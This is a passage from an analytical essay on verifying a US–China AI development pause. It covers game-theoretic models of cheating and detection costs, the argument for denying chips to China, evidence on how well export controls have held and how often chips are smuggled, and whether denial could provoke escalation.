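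He thinks AI will make such disputes worse, because better monitoring also means better spying. Analysts with AI could combine a laboratory's routine compliance reports with its electricity use, hiring and publications to work out when its next model is due. They could also store the reports and study them later with stronger tools. A government that expects this will share less, which leaves its rival with more doubt. The treaty's opponents in the rival country can then use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

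Daley tests this argument on the declaration rule rather than on a cap or pause. Under that rule, both countries would keep developing AI but would get advance warning of each other's largest training runs. Even this bargain appeals only to governments that do not expect a small lead to become permanent, because a leader who expected that would have no reason to give warning.

The cycle he describes is plausible but not inevitable. Coe and Vaynman compare two rounds of talks on the INF Treaty. Inspections looked too dangerous in the earlier round, but governments later judged the risk mild enough to accept them. Political change can therefore break the cycle, though it is less certain that engineers could break it alone.

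Daley's technical remedy is a system that confirms compliance while revealing as little else as possible, and keeps records that show the inspected country what the other side has learned. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six small verification tasks, but Daley regards the approach as unproven against a hostile government. He also wants the two countries to test methods together before their negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, but the work took two decades, and the AI industry could change completely in that time.

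### An agreement that gets harder to keep

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long a pause could last if checking costs money and computing power keeps growing. In his main example, a leader and a follower both stop improving their models but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind, but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because at first about 81% of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader's ideas, and copying helps less as the gap closes.

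Compute doubles every six months throughout the pause, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research doubles in speed every year. Neither country's best model changes, but a secret project that starts later has more chips and takes less time to catch up with the leader. That leaves the leader less time to discover the project and restart its own work.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the rival does not respond in time, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A cheater caught in time gets 1, so the pause deters cheating if

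1 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5,

which means that the chance of timely detection, *p*, must be at least 32%. When the follower needs 12 months to catch up, inspectors can be fairly slow. As that time shrinks, they must find cheating faster, and faster inspections cost more. Each country will pay up to 1.5 for monitoring, its gain from pausing instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
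|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Once the last column falls below 1, both countries would rather race than pay. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. Other assumptions move the date a long way:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would still agree |
|---|---|
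| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same amount of safety research, and check it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so both countries will give up more to protect it. Cheaper monitoring appears to help most, but month 31.8 is when the model stops applying, not when cooperation breaks down. The example assumes a 36-month pause, so after month 31.8 the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up.

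These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, and took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The results also depend on how dangerous an AI race would be. When Gan uses the scenario's own estimates, which give a race an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let a cheater win than restart. The follower knows this, so nothing deters it from cheating until safety research has made a race less deadly. Under these estimates, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

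Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium after the countries have signed and paid for inspections, because neither gains by pausing alone if it expects the other to race. The model shows when cooperation is possible, but not whether governments would choose it.

Two further assumptions favour the agreement: that inspectors never make a false accusation, and that monitoring costs only money. The military disadvantage that Coe and Vaynman describe would further reduce the gain from pausing and bring the dates forward. Another assumption, that the paused leader loses decisively if the follower overtakes it, works against the agreement. In the main example, a leader that waited out all 36 months would still reach the final level of AI first, in month 39.6.

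A 32% chance of detection also means that a secret project, if started, has a 68% chance of succeeding. The risk of detection deters a calculating government, but many legislators would refuse to rely on it. Reducing the project's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, about three and a half times as much as either country in the example would accept. This gap between deterring cheating and being safe from it resembles the dispute over three or seven inspections.

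In the model, the time to respond shrinks because compute keeps growing, so a pause that also stopped new chips from entering data centres would keep it from shrinking further. Inspectors could check for new chips more easily than they could check for research. This would cost the AI industry far more than the inspections would, and the companies that build data centres would resist it.

### The case for denying chips instead

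Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject this whole approach. Their argument, in a journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, has five steps:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon that inspectors can count. One model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon without any visible change.
2. China would cheat. American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it.
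3. China is behind in leading models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down.
4. The honest side would stop learning about the systems it had agreed to limit, while the cheat went on learning.
5. The United States and its allies control chips, chip-making tools and much of the talent. They should deny all of these to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and move as fast as they can. With good policy, Dodge and Hochberg think, this advantage could last close to ten years.

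Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody can inspect a general-purpose model and tell what it is intended for. This is a strong objection to a treaty that permits civilian models and bans military ones, but a weaker objection to a limit on the size of training runs, which applies whatever the model is for. They also say that computing time cannot be inspected or capped, but their own policy of denying chips to China depends on knowing where the chips go. If governments can track chips well enough to enforce that policy, they can track new ones well enough to help verify a treaty. Denial does have one practical advantage, since it does not require China to admit inspectors.

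It is reasonable to plan for China to cheat. The repeated game already assumes that a state will cheat whenever it gains by doing so, so this is an argument for inspections and a firm response rather than against any treaty. Dodge and Hochberg's history supports the need for a response, since the other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did little about it. The case of Soviet germ weapons is less relevant to a verified limit, because the treaty banning them had no inspectors. The wider record is less bleak than Dodge and Hochberg's examples. A survey of past agreements in War on the Rocks found that arms control is possible when relations are tense, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

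Their claim that China gains because it is behind depends on their prediction that China would cheat. If both sides really stopped, the United States would keep its lead. Salib (2026), by contrast, argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second. Beijing could therefore resist an honest pause for the same reason that Japan's navy hated its ratio.

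Stopping all research would endanger the honest side, as the fourth step implies. A cap or declaration rule would avoid most of this danger, because scientists could keep working below the limit and study how an opponent might use a larger model.

### How well have export controls held?

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. By Epoch AI's count, China owns about 1.12 million of the world's advanced AI chips, or 5.5%, though some chips with unknown owners may also be there. This is a small share for the second-largest AI power. The controls are probably a large part of the reason, although China might have bought fewer chips than it wanted even without them.

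The chip controls have also leaked. The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000. Dodge and Hochberg describe how Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that reportedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents, which found at least 11 organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services instead of buying them. They concede that these controls are "not policed today with anything like the rigor needed".

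BetaNews' 2025 article *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*, which retells a Reuters report, says American officials hid tracking devices in some shipments and Chinese buyers searched for them. That December, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, or half of a 10,000-chip site. Officials do catch some smugglers, but we can't tell from cases like this how many they miss.

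Changes in US policy may matter as much as smuggling. In April 2025 the US government blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to meet earlier rules, and in July it said it would allow them again. In December, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department changed its rules to allow this in January 2026, but by November the government was tightening access again. There is less evidence about smuggling in 2026, but a policy that changes this often is unlikely to keep chips out of China for ten years.

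Having fewer chips has not left China far behind either. Ferguson calls the controls a long-standing failure and thinks that China's AI industry is approaching parity with America's. Gan's model may help explain why. In the model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3 months, and cutting its own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5, but halving the rate at which it copies the leader adds 2.9. These figures also depend on illustrative inputs, but they imply that protecting research secrets could achieve more than restricting hardware. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models.

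### Could denial provoke a fight?

A rival that is denied a resource can expect its position to get worse, and Jervis's account of crisis stability suggests that a state may take risks when it expects this. Washington cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. The embargo was far harsher than any limit on chips, because Japan bought most of its oil from the United States and its fleet could not sail without it. Chinese factories and warships can run without Nvidia's best processors.

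China has responded to four years of chip controls with economic retaliation rather than war. It subsidised its own chip industry and in 2025 restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. The rare-earth dispute helped persuade Washington to let H20 sales resume.

This is fairly good evidence that partial denial is not very destabilising, but Dodge and Hochberg have a more ambitious goal. They want lasting technical superiority and "escalation dominance", the ability to prevail at every level of a conflict. Fujimoto and Benz describe a theory called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage the AI projects of a rival that seeks sole dominance in AI. Nobody has shown that governments would behave this way. If they would, denial becomes more dangerous as it nears success, so controls that leak are safer because they achieve less.

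Salib would use denial to get a deal, not to replace one: he wants Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI trade unless Beijing agrees to mutual limits. Suppose the threat lowers China's payoff from racing in the repeated game from 1 to 0, while the payoffs from complying and cheating stay at 3 and 4. The detection rate needed to deter China from cheating then falls from 1/18 to 1/27. But if Washington keeps the restrictions in place whatever China does, all three payoffs fall by the same amount and the required rate returns to 1/18. Chip controls therefore make a treaty easier to enforce only if China can expect to get the chips when it complies.
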